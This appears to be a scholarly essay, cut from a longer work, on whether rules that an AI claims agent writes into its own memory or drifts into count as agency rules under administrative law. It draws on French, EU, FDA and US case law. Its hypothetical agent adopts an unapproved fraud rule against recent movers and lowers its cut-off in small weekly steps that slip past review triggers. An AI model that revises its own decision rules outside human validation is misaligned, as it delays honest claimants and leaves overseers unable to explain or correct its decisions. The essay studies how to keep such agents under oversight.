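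An AI agent built on a language model complicates this premise because it can read a letter. If the woman writes that she moved in with her sister after losing her job, the agent may release her payment, and the state agency could then fairly say the address rule is open to argument. A tester could check this by sending the agent the same file with different explanations and counting how often it releases the payment. Some explanations should challenge the rule itself, for example with evidence that recent movers commit no more fraud than anyone else. If the agent makes exceptions for sympathetic circumstances but never responds to that evidence, the rule itself isn't open to argument, though claimants can still ask for exceptions.

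### Whether a line in memory is an agency statement

The agent's memory contains the line "New address in past 30 days: often fraudulent, hold", and no official has opened the file. Under the federal definition, a rule must be an "agency statement", so a lawyer arguing that the line is a rule must show both that it is a statement and that it is the agency's.

Form is the smaller obstacle. Haim observes that courts have been very flexible about what can be a rule, and the EPA directive that the D.C. Circuit vacated in 2003 was a press release. A sentence in plain English is easier to recognise as a rule than EPA's dilution formula was. A court could also find that the note was "designed" to carry out policy if it took that word to mean the note's function, but probably not if it took the word to require somebody's intention.

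Authorship is harder to establish, since a model wrote the criterion for its own later use. One argument for attributing it to the state agency is that only the agency has legal power to stop a benefit, and the letter to the claimant goes out in its name. If the agency accepts the hold on the woman's payment as its own act, it can hardly disown the criterion that produced it. The agency could disown the hold too, but then nobody with legal power has stopped her payment.

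This argument is weaker than it seems, because a decision can belong to an organisation even when the reason behind it does not. If a clerk rejects applicants from a town he dislikes, the rejections are the agency's decisions, but nobody would call his dislike the agency's policy. *Monell* drew a similar line between a city's policies and its employees' wrongdoing. But the comparison with a clerk becomes less convincing as his share of the work grows. If he alone decided every claim in the state for six months, his dislike would determine who got paid as surely as a regulation would.

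A rule can also be attributed to an agency because of how the system was designed. *Artificially Intelligent Regulation* (Cuéllar and Huq, 2022) discusses laws that would incorporate a learning algorithm, and argues that they would still involve human judgment. Somebody has chosen the goals, decided which data matter and reconciled competing values, even if they did so out of sight and much earlier. *Government by Algorithm* (Engstrom, Ho and two colleagues, 2020), a report for ACUS, likewise warns that software encodes legal and policy choices, and that engineers from outside an agency may lack the training to translate law into code faithfully. In the claims office, somebody wrote "hold claims that look suspicious", switched on the agent's memory and let it learn from its own past holds. The state agency made those choices, and rules of some kind were a foreseeable result.

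The design argument makes the state agency responsible for accumulating rules, but less clearly for this particular rule. Whoever switched on the memory could not have predicted a rule about addresses rather than, say, seasonal work. Cuéllar and Huq recognise that a learning system's standards can drift in ways its designers did not want, for example because someone specified its goal wrongly or an outsider manipulated it. They leave open whether such drift distorts the law or shows that experts and accountable officials need to step in again.

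The person with the most practical control may not be an official. *Bureaucracy as a Lens for Analyzing and Designing Algorithmic Systems*, by Pääkkönen, Nelimarkka and colleagues, compares algorithms to impartial bureaucratic rules and argues that discretionary power builds up wherever people are uncertain about how the algorithm operates. In the claims office, that power could lie with the contractor who maintains the memory, if no one else can explain a hold. A court looking for the official who made the policy might then find only the contractor.

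A rule is easier to attribute to an agency once somebody knows about it, and easiest if an official approved it. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* describes an arrangement for AI companies in which an AI system proposes a risk threshold under clear guidance and an accountable human accepts or rejects it. If a supervisor at the state agency had to approve every new note, the address rule would have an adopter and an adoption date. Even if the supervisor approved two hundred notes in an afternoon with little thought, the agency could no longer deny that the notes were its own.

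Whether knowing tolerance makes a rule policy is more disputed. Say the director leaves the threshold in place after receiving the lawyer's chart of holds. She could easily have ended the rule, and she now relies on its results, which looks much like adopting it. But officials leave many things alone for lack of time, and doing nothing supplies no reasons. Administrative law requires an agency's true reasons for what it did, as *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* points out, and does not accept plausible justifications made up afterwards. If the director explains in March that 0.30 strikes a fair balance between fraud and hardship, she has not explained why the agent held anyone's claim in January. So tolerance probably makes the rule hers once she has had a fair chance to check the chart, without justifying the earlier holds.

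It also matters whether anyone who knows about the rule has authority over benefits policy. An engineer who reads the note while fixing a fault has no such authority. Strandburg's *Rulemaking and Inscrutable Automated Decision Tools* examines systems in which different people set the goals, write the decision criteria and apply them to cases. Explanations have to pass between all of these people, and those who act under delegated authority have a duty to report facts that whoever delegated it would want to know. The claims agent both writes and applies criteria, so a caseworker no longer has the chance to question a new criterion on receiving it. On Strandburg's reasoning, the operator should replace that check, for example by having the engineer or the agent itself report each new criterion to someone who can change it.

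If a rule were attributable to an operator only when the operator knew about it, operators would have an incentive not to look. This is a good reason to also attribute to them any rule that a reasonable check would have found, much as appeals courts ask whether a city's policymakers should have known of a custom. What counts as a reasonable check depends on where the rule is. An engineer can read a playbook of 300 entries in a morning, but might need to run thousands of test claims to find a tendency in the model's weights.

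### What the published tests measure

Three of the tests concern the relation between the software's output and the person who acts on it. Engstrom and Ho expect that whether an algorithm is binding will depend largely on how much a human is involved in the decision. They do not recommend this test. They call the question highly subjective and warn that the answer can change with informal shifts in an agency's practice. For example, a court could find a tool advisory while caseworkers read each file, then find the same tool binding after a hiring freeze leaves them no time to do so.

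Coglianese and Lehr ask whether software supports a decision or determines it, and whether courts would review the decision at all. Their main example is the federal agency that oversees pipelines. It could lawfully choose which pipelines to inspect by flipping a coin, so it can certainly use an algorithm to choose them. They also see no legal problem with software that only informs an official's independent judgment. Legal difficulty begins when software determines a reviewable decision, for example by automatically ordering a company to shut down a section of pipeline. They offer the scheme as a rough guide, and it works well for tools whose role stays fixed, but the claims agent's role may vary from file to file, depending on whether a caseworker happens to check.

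*Government by Algorithm* says that the binding effect of software depends on the "level of adherence" to it and on how far the model adapts over time. Adherence is roughly the reverse of the departure rate, so an auditor can try to measure it. Adaptation is harder to interpret. A model that keeps changing may never settle into a single norm, which makes it look less like a rule, but each change also alters how the office treats claimants without anyone deciding that it should.

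Other tests concern the content of the rule. By Haim's account, Cuéllar and Huq would ask whether the algorithm creates substantive policy. Their own essay suggests looking at the cost function, a formula in many learning systems that assigns a penalty to each kind of error. They see writing one as an opportunity to show the public how a regulator trades one goal against another. Nobody has written down the penalties behind an accumulated threshold, but an analyst can work backwards from 0.30 to the trade-off it implies. This test therefore works well for numerical cut-offs. It is less useful for a rule such as "ask for a second document", because people could argue at length about whether it contains any policy.

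Strandburg compares the development of decision criteria to rulemaking in both public and private organisations, and focuses more on what the makers of the criteria must explain than on how a court would classify them. Machine-learning models are often too complicated to explain directly, but Strandburg argues that information about a tool's design, function and use can serve much of the purpose that explanations serve in ordinary rulemaking. But when nobody can follow a model, it is still harder to tell whether the criteria will work for unusual cases, and harder for data scientists and subject specialists to understand each other. An accumulated rule offers even less to explain, since nobody designed it. The state agency could describe how it set up the agent and how the agent now behaves, but it would have no reasons to give for why 0.30 seemed right.

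Talbert looks at how software affects the official record, and would consider rulemaking only where three conditions all hold. Officials must be required to use the system in decisions about benefits, liberty or other protected interests. The system must limit the legally permissible lines of reasoning open to them across cases. And that limit must be built into the record that courts review. He expressly excludes threshold adjustments that neither change the available reasoning nor materially affect the pattern of outcomes.

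Most threshold changes would fail Talbert's test, because moving a cut-off changes which claims the agent holds, not how an official may reason about them. Yet the contractor's new cut-off of 0.10 delayed 656 more honest claims, which is a material effect by any ordinary standard. It is unclear whether Talbert would consider that effect enough without a restriction on reasoning. He deliberately made the test narrow so that it would not cover every software update, but under it a change to a drop-down menu could need public comment when a change that delays hundreds of people's rent money does not.

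### The case for internal management

Haim objects more fundamentally that many government algorithms are management tools, which the binding-norm test suits badly. An agency with hundreds of caseworkers has to make their decisions consistent, whether by writing a manual, reviewing samples of their work, or giving them all the same risk score. On Haim's reading, courts developed the test to protect outsiders from coercion, not to preserve the freedom of front-line staff. Haim would therefore let agencies direct their staff through software without consulting the public first, where the public's rights are not directly affected.

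The test would also be hard to apply, because people's reliance on software changes. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who screened reports of child abuse tended to ignore an algorithm's recommendations, so the county required them to follow a protocol based on those recommendations. In other offices, staff come to treat a tool as a rigid rule although managers meant it as a supplement. An agency introducing a tool therefore can't know whether it will bind. Haim cites *Algorithmic Rules and Algorithmic Guidance*, by Henderson and Krass, for this instability and for the view that a tool's outputs do not bind if staff have a sound way to override them.

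Winning in court would also achieve little. Courts usually declare that the rule is not binding, and the agency may then adopt it properly or carry on as before. Caseworkers who trust the software will probably keep following it. Haim also considers public comment least useful for internal practice, because its main benefit is that outsiders can tell the agency things about their own field that it does not know.

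Haim would prefer to treat suitable algorithms as guidance, which Kessler and Sabel (2021), in *The Uncertain Future of Administrative Law*, describe as a kind of provisional rule that invites revision. Haim imagines an applicant who receives a preliminary ruling from the software, objects, and gets a reasoned decision from an official. Officials' recorded reasons for departing from the software's rulings could grow into a body of precedent.

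Much of this is persuasive for a tool that helps managers supervise staff, but it does not excuse the 0.30 cut-off. Under Haim's own limits, an algorithm that decides outright, or that strongly dictates what front-line staff do, works as a binding rule and should go through full notice and comment. Haim exempts only a system with a robust way to override it. The claims agent stops payment without asking a caseworker, and an official can't meaningfully override a cut-off they have never heard of.

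Calling a rule "management" also implies that a manager chose it. When an agency gives its caseworkers a risk score to make them consistent, someone senior has decided how they should use their discretion, but nobody senior at the state agency decided that people who have just moved should wait for their money. In this respect, the agent's accumulated rules are more like the clerks' habits that managers adopt software to control. The argument for leaving managers free to manage therefore supports letting the director tell the agent what to do, but not leaving the agent's own rules unreviewed.

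*Agency Control and Internally Binding Norms* proposes considerations for assessing guidance to staff, and here they conflict. The address note looks internal because the state agency could lawfully hold a doubtful claim without it and because its only audience is the agent. But the note puts severe pressure on claimants, and the agency has no procedure for contesting it. The audience seems the weakest consideration here, because human staff can at least tell a claimant's lawyer what a manual written only for them contains.

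### Where the tests disagree

The table shows how far the tests diverge across five variations on the claims office. "Yes" means the test would probably treat the rule as binding policy.

| Case | Human involvement | Determinative role | Adherence | Substantive policy | Talbert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cut-off selects claims and a caseworker then decides them | Probably not | No | Depends on how often caseworkers disagree | Yes, if selection means a long wait | No |
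| The agent regularly holds one group's claims but has no stored rule | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably not |
| The agent learns a threshold from approvals, and caseworkers confirm each hold | Probably not | No | Yes | Yes | Probably not |
| Hundreds of copies share one note, and caseworkers may release holds | Unclear | Unclear | Yes, if releases are rare | Yes | Probably not |
| The agent alone applies a correct reading of the statute | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |

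The Social Security Administration's fast track for disability claims is a real example of a triage cut-off, and Engstrom and Ho find arguments on both sides of whether its threshold counts as policy. The probability threshold takes a claim out of standard review, which binds lower-level staff to that extent, and being paid months earlier matters to a claimant. But a review team still decides each selected claim, the criteria for the benefit stay the same, and a claimant who wins later receives back pay. The agency took public comments, but only because the fast track required changes to existing procedural rules, so the episode doesn't settle whether the threshold itself required public comment.

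In the claims office, the answer should depend on whether the state agency keeps paying while a caseworker looks at the file. If it does, the cut-off mostly organises work, but if payment stops, the cut-off determines who waits, whatever the caseworker concludes. Haim makes a related point about Michigan, where the trouble came less from flagging possible fraud than from sending out penalties automatically without robust review. The distinction between supportive and determinative software is also incomplete, because the same cut-off supports a human decision on claims above 0.30 and determines the outcome for claims below it, which nobody looks at. Leaving those claims unreviewed may be harmless to the claimants the agency pays, but it sets how much fraud the state will accept.

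A fixed numerical threshold could make a triage rule easier to challenge in court. Courts usually refuse to review an agency's choice of whom to pursue. But Engstrom and Ho cite decisions that treated such a choice as a reviewable general policy when it applied a permanent standard or was "mechanical" in form.

**A regularity without a stored rule.** An engineer finds that the agent held 480 of the last 500 claims from people who had just moved, but nothing in its instructions or memory mentions addresses. The agent might be responding to the move itself, or to something else that is more common among recent movers, such as gaps in their work records. To find out, the engineer could rerun copies of the 500 files, changing only the date of the move to two years earlier. If holds fell from 480 to 60, the move would be driving the decisions, but if they fell only to 450, something else would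 be.

In the first of those results, the agent treats a recent move much as a written rule would, and a claimant has the same reason to object. Most of the tests would count this pattern as policy, because they depend on who decides or what the decision does. Talbert's probably would not, since no screen or menu limits what the agent may consider. The premise about attribution is hardest to defend here, because there is no text for anyone to read or approve. That changes once the engineer has written up the result of her experiment and sent it to the director, because the agency then has a description of the pattern and has to decide whether to keep it.

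**A threshold learned from approvals.** Here the agent recommends holds, caseworkers accept or reject them, and the agent adjusts until it recommends a hold at 0.22. A caseworker has confirmed every hold, so every hold meets the tests for human involvement. An adherence test gives the opposite answer, because caseworkers now agree with the agent 97% of the time. But a single adherence figure can't show whether the agent adapted to the caseworkers or they adapted to it. ICE's override rate, for example, was low partly because ICE had fitted the software to officers' own habits. A record of the agent's recommendations and the caseworkers' decisions over time could show the state agency which had changed, if the agency had kept the agent's early recommendations.

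The state agency might defend the 0.22 threshold as policy made case by case, which Talbert acknowledges courts have long allowed. That defence would be stronger if the caseworkers had given reasons, because later officials could then see what each decision stood for. A caseworker who clicks "approve" agrees only to one hold, so even five thousand approvals do not amount to a decision about where the threshold should be.

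**One rule in hundreds of copies.** A copy of the agent in each county reads the same note about recent movers, and a local caseworker can release any hold. Scale has little bearing on the tests, which apply to one decision at a time. Each decision looks the same whether the note governs fifty claims or fifty thousand. Scale does support two of the argument's premises. A rule that applies in every county is more clearly general, and the note is easier to attribute because somebody at the state agency chose to share the memory.

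Scale also reverses the usual distribution of discretion. Every caseworker can make an exception for the person in front of her, but nobody has the job of reconsidering the note. A court looking for front-line discretion would find plenty. Another court might ask whether the agency as a whole remains free to change its mind. It might find that the agency is free in theory, since an engineer could delete the note in a minute, but that claimants have no way to reach anyone who would consider deleting it. The second court would have the better reason to call the note binding, because caseworkers could make two hundred separate releases in two hundred counties without changing the note.

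**A correct reading of the statute.** Suppose state law provides benefits only for weeks when a person can work, and the agent has come to refuse payment for any week a claimant reports spending entirely in hospital. Nobody adopted the rule, it applies to everyone, and the agent applies it on its own, so the tests based on human involvement would all treat it as binding policy. But if the statute does mean that, the rule settles nothing the legislature left open. Talbert's test reaches the same result, because it protects only lines of reasoning that the law permits. Haim sees no reason why software could not be interpretive in this way, at least when it translates an agency's existing standards into another form.

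This case shows that without the premise about open questions, a state agency would have to consult the public before its agent could obey the law. But the exemption should be narrow. The agent may have learned the rule by imitating past refusals, in which case it is right by luck and the next batch of cases could change the rule. The rule may also be a proxy, such as refusing payment whenever the claimant's phone has been near a hospital all week. That test would also exclude nurses and people visiting a sick parent, and it does not follow from the words "able to work". Even if the rule is sound, a claimant who did paid work on a laptop from her hospital bed should be able to argue that the agent has misread the statute, and she can do that only if someone tells her how the agent read it.

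## Decision rules that change while in use

An AI agent that revises its own notes, or learns from each day's approvals, may apply a different rule every week. Its interpretation of the statute may therefore change before the state agency has worked it out and written to the claimant. Rulemaking depends on a text that stays the same while officials propose it, the public comments on it and judges compare it with what the agency did.

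Suppose the claims agent adjusts its cut-off every Monday. If officials allow thirty days for comments and another thirty before the rule takes effect, a cut-off they propose on 1 March would not apply until the end of April, even if they answered every comment immediately. By then the agent would have replaced it eight times. The agency could stop the agent from adjusting the cut-off in the meantime, but the effect of a fixed cut-off would still change if fraud declined.

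The agency could instead approve the agent once, before launch. Haim observes that most schemes for holding government algorithms to account are static assessments like this, and cites earlier work that called this the "snapshot" problem. The legal scholar Janneke Gerards explains in Verfassungsblog's *Machine learning and profiling in the PNR system* (2023) that the data around an algorithm change after it has been validated. If the algorithm cannot adapt, it soon loses its relevance, and if it keeps learning, the people responsible for it can easily lose track of how it works.

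Frequent changes also mean that people in the same circumstances are treated differently. One claimant with a score of 0.28 applies while the cut-off is 0.30, and the agent pays him. Another with the same score applies a week later, when the cut-off is 0.27, and waits two months. This isn't unlawful in itself, since any change of policy can treat people differently before and after it takes effect. But when an agency changes policy openly, the second claimant can find out the date and the reason, and a court can review the reason. Here nobody gave a reason for the change. If she appeals after the cut-off has returned to 0.30, an official who reruns her claim will find that it passes and may never learn why the agent held it.

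A French lawsuit has run into a slower version of this problem. The CNAF, the national family-benefits fund, uses an algorithm to score the people it pays and choose whom to check. According to La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026), 25 organisations are asking the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to ban the algorithm, in a case that began in October 2024. In January 2026 the fund replaced its 2018 model. In a February filing, La Quadrature du Net (2026), the digital-rights group leading the case, said it had asked for the 2018 model, which was in use when the fund made the decision being challenged, and was still waiting for an answer. The claimants were now arguing about two models, without a copy of the old one or a ruling on it. An agent that changed its cut-off every Monday would have gone through about 65 versions by that point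 in the case.

### The French Constitutional Council

In 2018 the French parliament widened the circumstances in which a public body may decide an individual's case by algorithm alone. Opponents challenged the law before the Constitutional Council, which checks statutes against the constitution. Part of their argument could also apply to the claims office. They argued that some algorithms can revise the rules they apply, so officials would not know which rules lay behind a decision. In their view, the administration would have abandoned its rulemaking power to software, and the rules could not be published because nobody could determine them in advance.

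The Conseil constitutionnel (2018) upheld the law in decision 2018-765 DC, but read it narrowly. A public body may use an algorithm to assess someone's situation only under rules and criteria that the controller has defined in advance. In data protection, the controller is whoever decides why and how to process personal data, which in the claims office is the operator. On that reading, the law did not give away rulemaking power, because the software would be applying rules the controller had already made.

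The Council also relied on three conditions for deciding by algorithm alone. First, the decision must state that an algorithm produced it, and the person may ask for the algorithm's main characteristics. Second, the person must be able to appeal within the administration, and the official who hears the appeal may not rely on the algorithm alone. Third, the algorithm may not process sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnic origin. Under the first condition, a body may not use an algorithm alone if it can't disclose how the algorithm works without breaching a secret that the law protects. A fraud-control agency that insists on keeping its criteria secret may therefore have to give up full automation.

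The limit on self-revision comes from a duty to explain. The controller must keep command of the algorithm and its changes, so that it can tell the person, in detail and in intelligible form, how it applied the algorithm to their case. An amendment in the Assemblée nationale, the lower house, had proposed almost the same wording to stop officials from issuing automatic decisions with algorithms that they no longer mastered and could not explain. The Conseil constitutionnel concluded from this duty that algorithms that can revise their own rules without the controller's control and validation cannot be the sole basis of an individual administrative decision.

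The hypothetical claims agent would fail this test. It holds payments on its own, and when it writes "New address in past 30 days: often fraudulent, hold", it adopts a rule that no official has validated. The limit, as worded, covers algorithms *capable* of revising their rules, so the state agency would breach it by enabling a memory that the agent writes itself, even in a month when the notes did not change.

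One remedy is a queue in which an official accepts or rejects each note the agent proposes before the agent can use it. This would probably satisfy the Council if the official understood what each note would do, but the experiment with the memory about skimming novels showed that reading a note does not always reveal its effect. Validation is required because officials have a duty to explain decisions, and an official who cannot predict which claims a note will affect will be unable to explain a hold to the claimant later. The official would therefore have to test the note on past claims as well as read it. A store of past cases would also need testing, because it affects the agent's decisions even though it contains no rule to read.

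The limit is weak because it covers only decisions made on the "sole basis" of an algorithm. If a caseworker clicks "approve" on every hold, the decision no longer rests on the algorithm alone, so the limit doesn't apply, no matter how much the agent rewrites its notes. According to a report available on Vie publique, the French government's information site, courts and researchers have questioned how substantial the human role really is in decisions that public bodies call only "partially automated".

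The Council has since applied the idea to software that makes no decisions about people. The law for the 2024 Paris Olympics allowed an experiment with software that alerts staff to possible dangers in video of public places. The Conseil constitutionnel (2023) listed the 2018 decision among its precedents on algorithms and upheld the experiment, partly because people would keep control of the software's development and of any changes to it.

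### The EU judgment on air passengers

A 2016 EU directive requires airlines to send booking records to a unit in each member state that screens passengers for possible links to terrorism or serious crime. The unit may compare the records with databases of wanted people or with "pre-determined criteria", such as a last-minute ticket bought with cash on a route that drug traffickers use. An officer must review every match individually before the unit passes it on. No decision rests on the software alone, so the French limit would not apply.

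The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Ligue des droits humains* (2022) ruled out self-learning systems that can change how they assess passengers "without human intervention or review", including by altering their criteria or how those criteria are weighted. The Court reasoned first that the legislation requires pre-determined criteria, which excludes criteria that a system alters during use. It also reasoned that officers might find it impossible to understand why an opaque program had picked out a passenger. Their individual review would then be pointless, and a passenger who suspected discrimination would lose the right to an effective remedy in court.

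The directive requires the units to review the criteria regularly. The Court added that they must update the criteria as circumstances change and use what they have learned to reduce the number of innocent people picked out. So the judgment requires the criteria to change, but forbids changing them without supervision. It also requires the units to document all of the processing, including the officers' own reviews. Passengers need not see the criteria at the administrative stage, but they must be able to understand how the criteria and the programs work well enough to decide whether to sue. If they sue, the court must be able to examine the criteria, and the passengers must be able to as well unless state security is at stake.

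Neither ruling concerned an agent with a written memory, but the reasoning gives fairly clear answers for most arrangements in the claims office.

| Arrangement | French decision | Reasoning in *Ligue des droits humains* |
|---|---|---|
| The agent rewrites its notes and holds claims alone | Not allowed | Not allowed |
| The agent rewrites its notes, and a caseworker checks every hold | Outside the limit | Not allowed |
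| The agent rewrites its notes and holds claims alone, and an official audits the notes once a month | Probably not allowed | Unclear |
| The agent proposes notes, and an official tests and approves each one before use | Allowed | Allowed |

The monthly audit could count as "intervention or review", which may include a check after a rule takes effect, but probably not as "validation", which suggests approval beforehand. Gerards calls the Court's sentence rather ambiguous and reads it as permitting machine learning under very strict conditions, while others read it as a ban in practice. The Court's wording also covers changes to the weighting of criteria. An agent that writes in ordinary language makes such a change if it replaces "often fraudulent" with "usually fraudulent", because it keeps the criterion but gives it more weight.

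The EU judgment applies directly only to passenger screening, because it interprets the word "pre-determined" in one directive. A benefits claimant would have to rely on the argument about effective remedies, which comes from the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and applies beyond passenger screening. That argument is also better, because an official's quick look at the notes does not help a claimant who cannot find out why the agent held her payment.

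Gerards also objects on Verfassungsblog that the Court trusts people too much. Officers who set criteria from experience can hold stereotypes too, and it is far from obvious that their profiles would produce fewer false matches. Human approval of an agent's notes is open to the same criticism. An official who already believes that people who move house are dishonest will approve the address rule without hesitation. Approval therefore needs to be based on evidence, but an official who must approve two hundred notes a week won't have time to examine it.

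### Approving the procedure for change

An operator could seek review of the procedure for changing rules instead of each change. The operator would propose how far the agent may change a rule, what evidence a change requires, which named official must approve changes the agent may not make alone, and what event would send the procedure back for review. The public could comment once on the whole proposal.

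Kessler and Sabel give a reason to think administrative law could accept such an arrangement. They see guidance as provisional because agencies increasingly face problems so poorly understood that nobody can estimate the probabilities of different outcomes. Guidance lets agencies act, learn and correct themselves. Each step should inform the next, as when a regulator authorises a product but requires its sellers to report side effects, or resets a pollution limit as knowledge of the pollutant improves.

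Kessler and Sabel also propose that judges examine the reasoning that led an agency to adopt its guidance and keep it, rather than ask whether the guidance has become so binding that it needed notice and comment. They call this process review. Judges would check whether the agency considered the evidence and answered objections. They would also check whether it acknowledged departing from its earlier position, or refusing to, and gave plausible reasons. People could ask for this review as soon as they knew of a flaw, without waiting for the guidance to become final.

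This would be a good trade for the woman with a score of 0.31. She would lose the argument that the cut-off needed public comment, but she would no longer have to prove that it binds anyone, and the state agency would fail the review at once because it has no reasons for choosing 0.30. The trade is worse for people who never sue. Public comment protects them without any effort, whereas process review happens only if somebody knows about the rule and goes to court.

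Kessler and Sabel also recognise that acting and learning go together most easily when decisions are reversible and information is easy to get. Neither condition holds in the claims office, where back pay does not undo an eviction and the agency rarely learns whether the people it delayed were honest. The operator could improve the information, at some cost, by paying a random sample of claims just above the cut-off and investigating all of them afterwards. Without a similar check, an agent that adjusts the cut-off from experience is learning mostly from its own decisions to hold claims.

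FDA already approves procedures for changing medical software. A manufacturer must ordinarily go back to the agency before making a significant change to a device. In December 2022, Congress added section 515C to the food and drug statute, which lets FDA approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without a new application. FDA's December 2024 final guidance on devices that use AI recommends that a plan have three parts.

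| Part of the plan | What the manufacturer sets out | Counterpart in the claims office |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | The specific changes it expects to make, and whether the software will make them automatically | The cut-off may move between 0.25 and 0.35; the agent may not add new grounds for a hold |
| Modification protocol | The data and methods for each change, the tests that the changed device must pass, and how users will receive the update | A move requires results from the random sample, a trial on last month's claims, and a dated notice to caseworkers |
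| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together | How many honest claimants the agent would delay at each end of the range |

A change outside the plan generally needs a new submission if it is significant enough to have needed one without the plan. This gives the manufacturer a reason to be specific, because a vague plan is harder to get approved, but a narrow one soon stops covering the changes the manufacturer wants to make. For a benefits agency, the comparable limit comes from the body-scanner case, in which Judge Ginsburg refused to let TSA rely on a very broad regulation and fill in strict duties later. A plan that let the cut-off be "any value that the agent finds effective" would work the same way as that regulation, and nobody could usefully comment on it.

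The comparison with medicine has weaknesses. The maker of a device that reads x-rays can promise that no change will make it less accurate, because each x-ray has a correct reading. A cut-off can't be checked in this way because it rests partly on a value judgment. Kessler and Sabel cite a 1974 D.C. Circuit decision on this situation, under which an official who makes a policy judgment that the facts cannot settle should say so and explain what persuaded him. The state agency could comply by stating why it is willing to go as low as 0.25. It would also need someone to review and approve its plan, as FDA does for devices. FDA is independent of the companies whose plans it approves, but the state agency would be approving a plan for its own agent, so public comment would matter more than it does for a device.

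### A cut-off that may move between 0.25 and 0.35

Suppose the state agency goes through that public procedure and adopts the range of 0.25 to 0.35. The formula for working back from a cut-off to the relative harm of the two errors implies that the agent may now treat a wrongful hold as anywhere from 0.33 to 0.54 times as bad as a missed fraud. The agency decides about 4,000 claims a month, and near the cut-off about 30 claims fall in each 0.01 of the score. The agent therefore holds about 300 more claims a month at 0.25 than at 0.35, and if the scores are calibrated, about 210 of those claimants are honest. The range leaves the agent a large choice, but commenters can see it and argue for a narrower one.

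The plan also lets the agent move the cut-off by 0.01 a week without approval, but requires a new review if a change would alter the outcome of more than 2% of claims. The agent starts with a cut-off of 0.30 and lowers it every Monday. An engineer measures the effect by rerunning the same month's 4,000 claims under different cut-offs.

| Week | Cut-off | Cost of a wrongful hold, in missed frauds | Outcomes that differ from the previous week's version | Outcomes that differ from the reviewed version |
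|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.43 | | |
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.41 | 30 (0.75%) | 30 (0.75%) |
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 30 (0.75%) | 60 (1.5%) |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 30 (0.75%) | 90 (2.25%) |
| 4 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 30 (0.75%) | 120 (3%) |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 30 (0.75%) | 150 (3.75%) |

If the engineer compares each version with the one before, the trigger never fires, because each change was within the rules. Yet by week 5 the agent is holding 150 more claims a month, about 109 of them honest. The trigger would fire in week 3 if she compared each version with the one the public saw. An operator that writes "review any change affecting more than 2% of claims" may not notice that it hasn't said which version to compare against.

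Here the outer limit of 0.25 at least keeps the cut-off from falling any further. A plan that limited only the size of each step would not. If the agent could lower the cut-off by up to 5% of its current value each week, it could go from 0.30 to below 0.10 in 22 weeks, since 0.30 × 0.95²² is about 0.097. The contractor in the earlier example moved the cut-off to that level in one afternoon. A supervisor might well have questioned the contractor's edit, but to stop the agent, the supervisor would have had to question one of 22 much smaller edits.

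Approvals can cause the same slide more slowly. Suppose the trigger fires at 0.27, the named official approves the new level, and 0.27 becomes the baseline. The agent can now go down to 0.25 without setting off the trigger again, and next year somebody may propose extending the range to 0.22 because the agent has been at the bottom of it for months. Section 515C guards against a similar chain in medical devices. A company may get a new device cleared by showing that it is equivalent to an existing one, but it must compare the new device with the version that FDA cleared, before any changes under a plan. The state agency could likewise keep the cut-off from the public procedure as a permanent second baseline and return to the public once the current cut-off is far from it, regardless of who approved the steps.

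Limits on single settings also fail to limit their combined effect. If a plan covers ten settings, such as the cut-off and the number of days that count as a "recent" move, and each may alter up to 1% of outcomes, together they could alter 10%. The engineer can catch this by counting the people whose outcomes change across the whole system, rather than comparing totals. If an agent releases 60 claims it would previously have held and holds 60 it would have released, the hold rate stays the same, but 120 people get a different result.

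Even that count can hide a change concentrated in one group. In week 2, the 60 altered outcomes are 1.5% of all claims, so no trigger is set off. But if 45 of them belong to people who have just moved, and there are 300 such people that month, the agent has changed the result for 15% of that group. The plan would need a separate trigger for each group the agency has reason to worry about, but an agent that finds its own patterns may be hardest on people nobody thought to list, such as students whose leases end in the same week.

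## Agents run by private organisations

Companies run most AI agents, and they can change a cut-off every week without consulting anyone. Suppose a private insurer sells unemployment insurance and uses the same claims agent as the state agency, with the same 0.30 cut-off and the same note about recent movers. A customer with a score of 0.31 waits as long for her money as she would at the state agency. But notice-and-comment requirements don't apply to private companies, so she can't argue that the insurer should have consulted the public about the cut-off.

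### The case for leaving firms alone

Agencies consult the public partly because their unelected officials use power that a legislature gave them. An insurer has no such power. Its customer signed a contract, and she can buy a policy elsewhere if she dislikes how it treats her. Firms may also set policy more or less as they like. A shop that accepts returns for 14 days doesn't have to explain why it didn't choose 30. Public comment on every such number would be slow and would show competitors how the business works.

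US constitutional law also treats such decisions as private. In *American Manufacturers Mutual Insurance v. Sullivan* (1999), injured workers in Pennsylvania sued insurers that had withheld payment for medical treatment while reviewers checked whether it was necessary. State law expressly allowed the insurers to do this, but the Supreme Court held that they were still making their own decisions, so due process did not apply to them. The private insurer's hold on the customer's claim looks much the same.

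This objection defeats any general duty of notice and comment for firms, but not the whole argument about accumulated rules. Under that argument, the operator should still find out what its rule is and have a reason for it, even without the public procedure. The insurer's cut-off applies as generally as the state agency's, and people are equally unable to challenge it if they don't know it exists. The appeal to a firm's freedom to set policy also depends on somebody at the firm having set it. Nobody at the insurer chose 0.30 the way the shop's manager chose 14 days, and the insurer's directors might be dismayed to learn that the cut-off is driving away honest customers who have just moved.

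In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, the law already requires directors to make a good-faith effort to have the main risks of the business reported to them. After contaminated ice cream from Blue Bell killed three people, the state's supreme court let a shareholder sue the directors in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), because the board seemed to have no system for monitoring food safety. An insurer whose agent decides every claim has a similar reason to monitor the agent. But directors breach this duty only by acting in bad faith, and customers can't enforce it because it is owed to the company and its shareholders.

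### Customers who cannot leave

Being free to switch insurers does little for a nursing home patient who learns that hers will stop paying in two days. Switching might not help her anyway. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New* (Potter, 2026) reports that naviHealth, which predicts how long patients will need care, served Humana as well as its own parent, UnitedHealth. Other people are judged by companies they never chose, such as credit bureaus that score them for banks. Even a customer who is free to leave needs information to compare companies, and an insurer can't disclose a cut-off it is unaware of.

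A private cut-off can also affect more people than many regulations do. Potter, a critic of the insurance industry, writes that insurers in the public programme Medicare Advantage decided nearly 50 million requests for advance approval of treatment in 2023 and refused 3.2 million.

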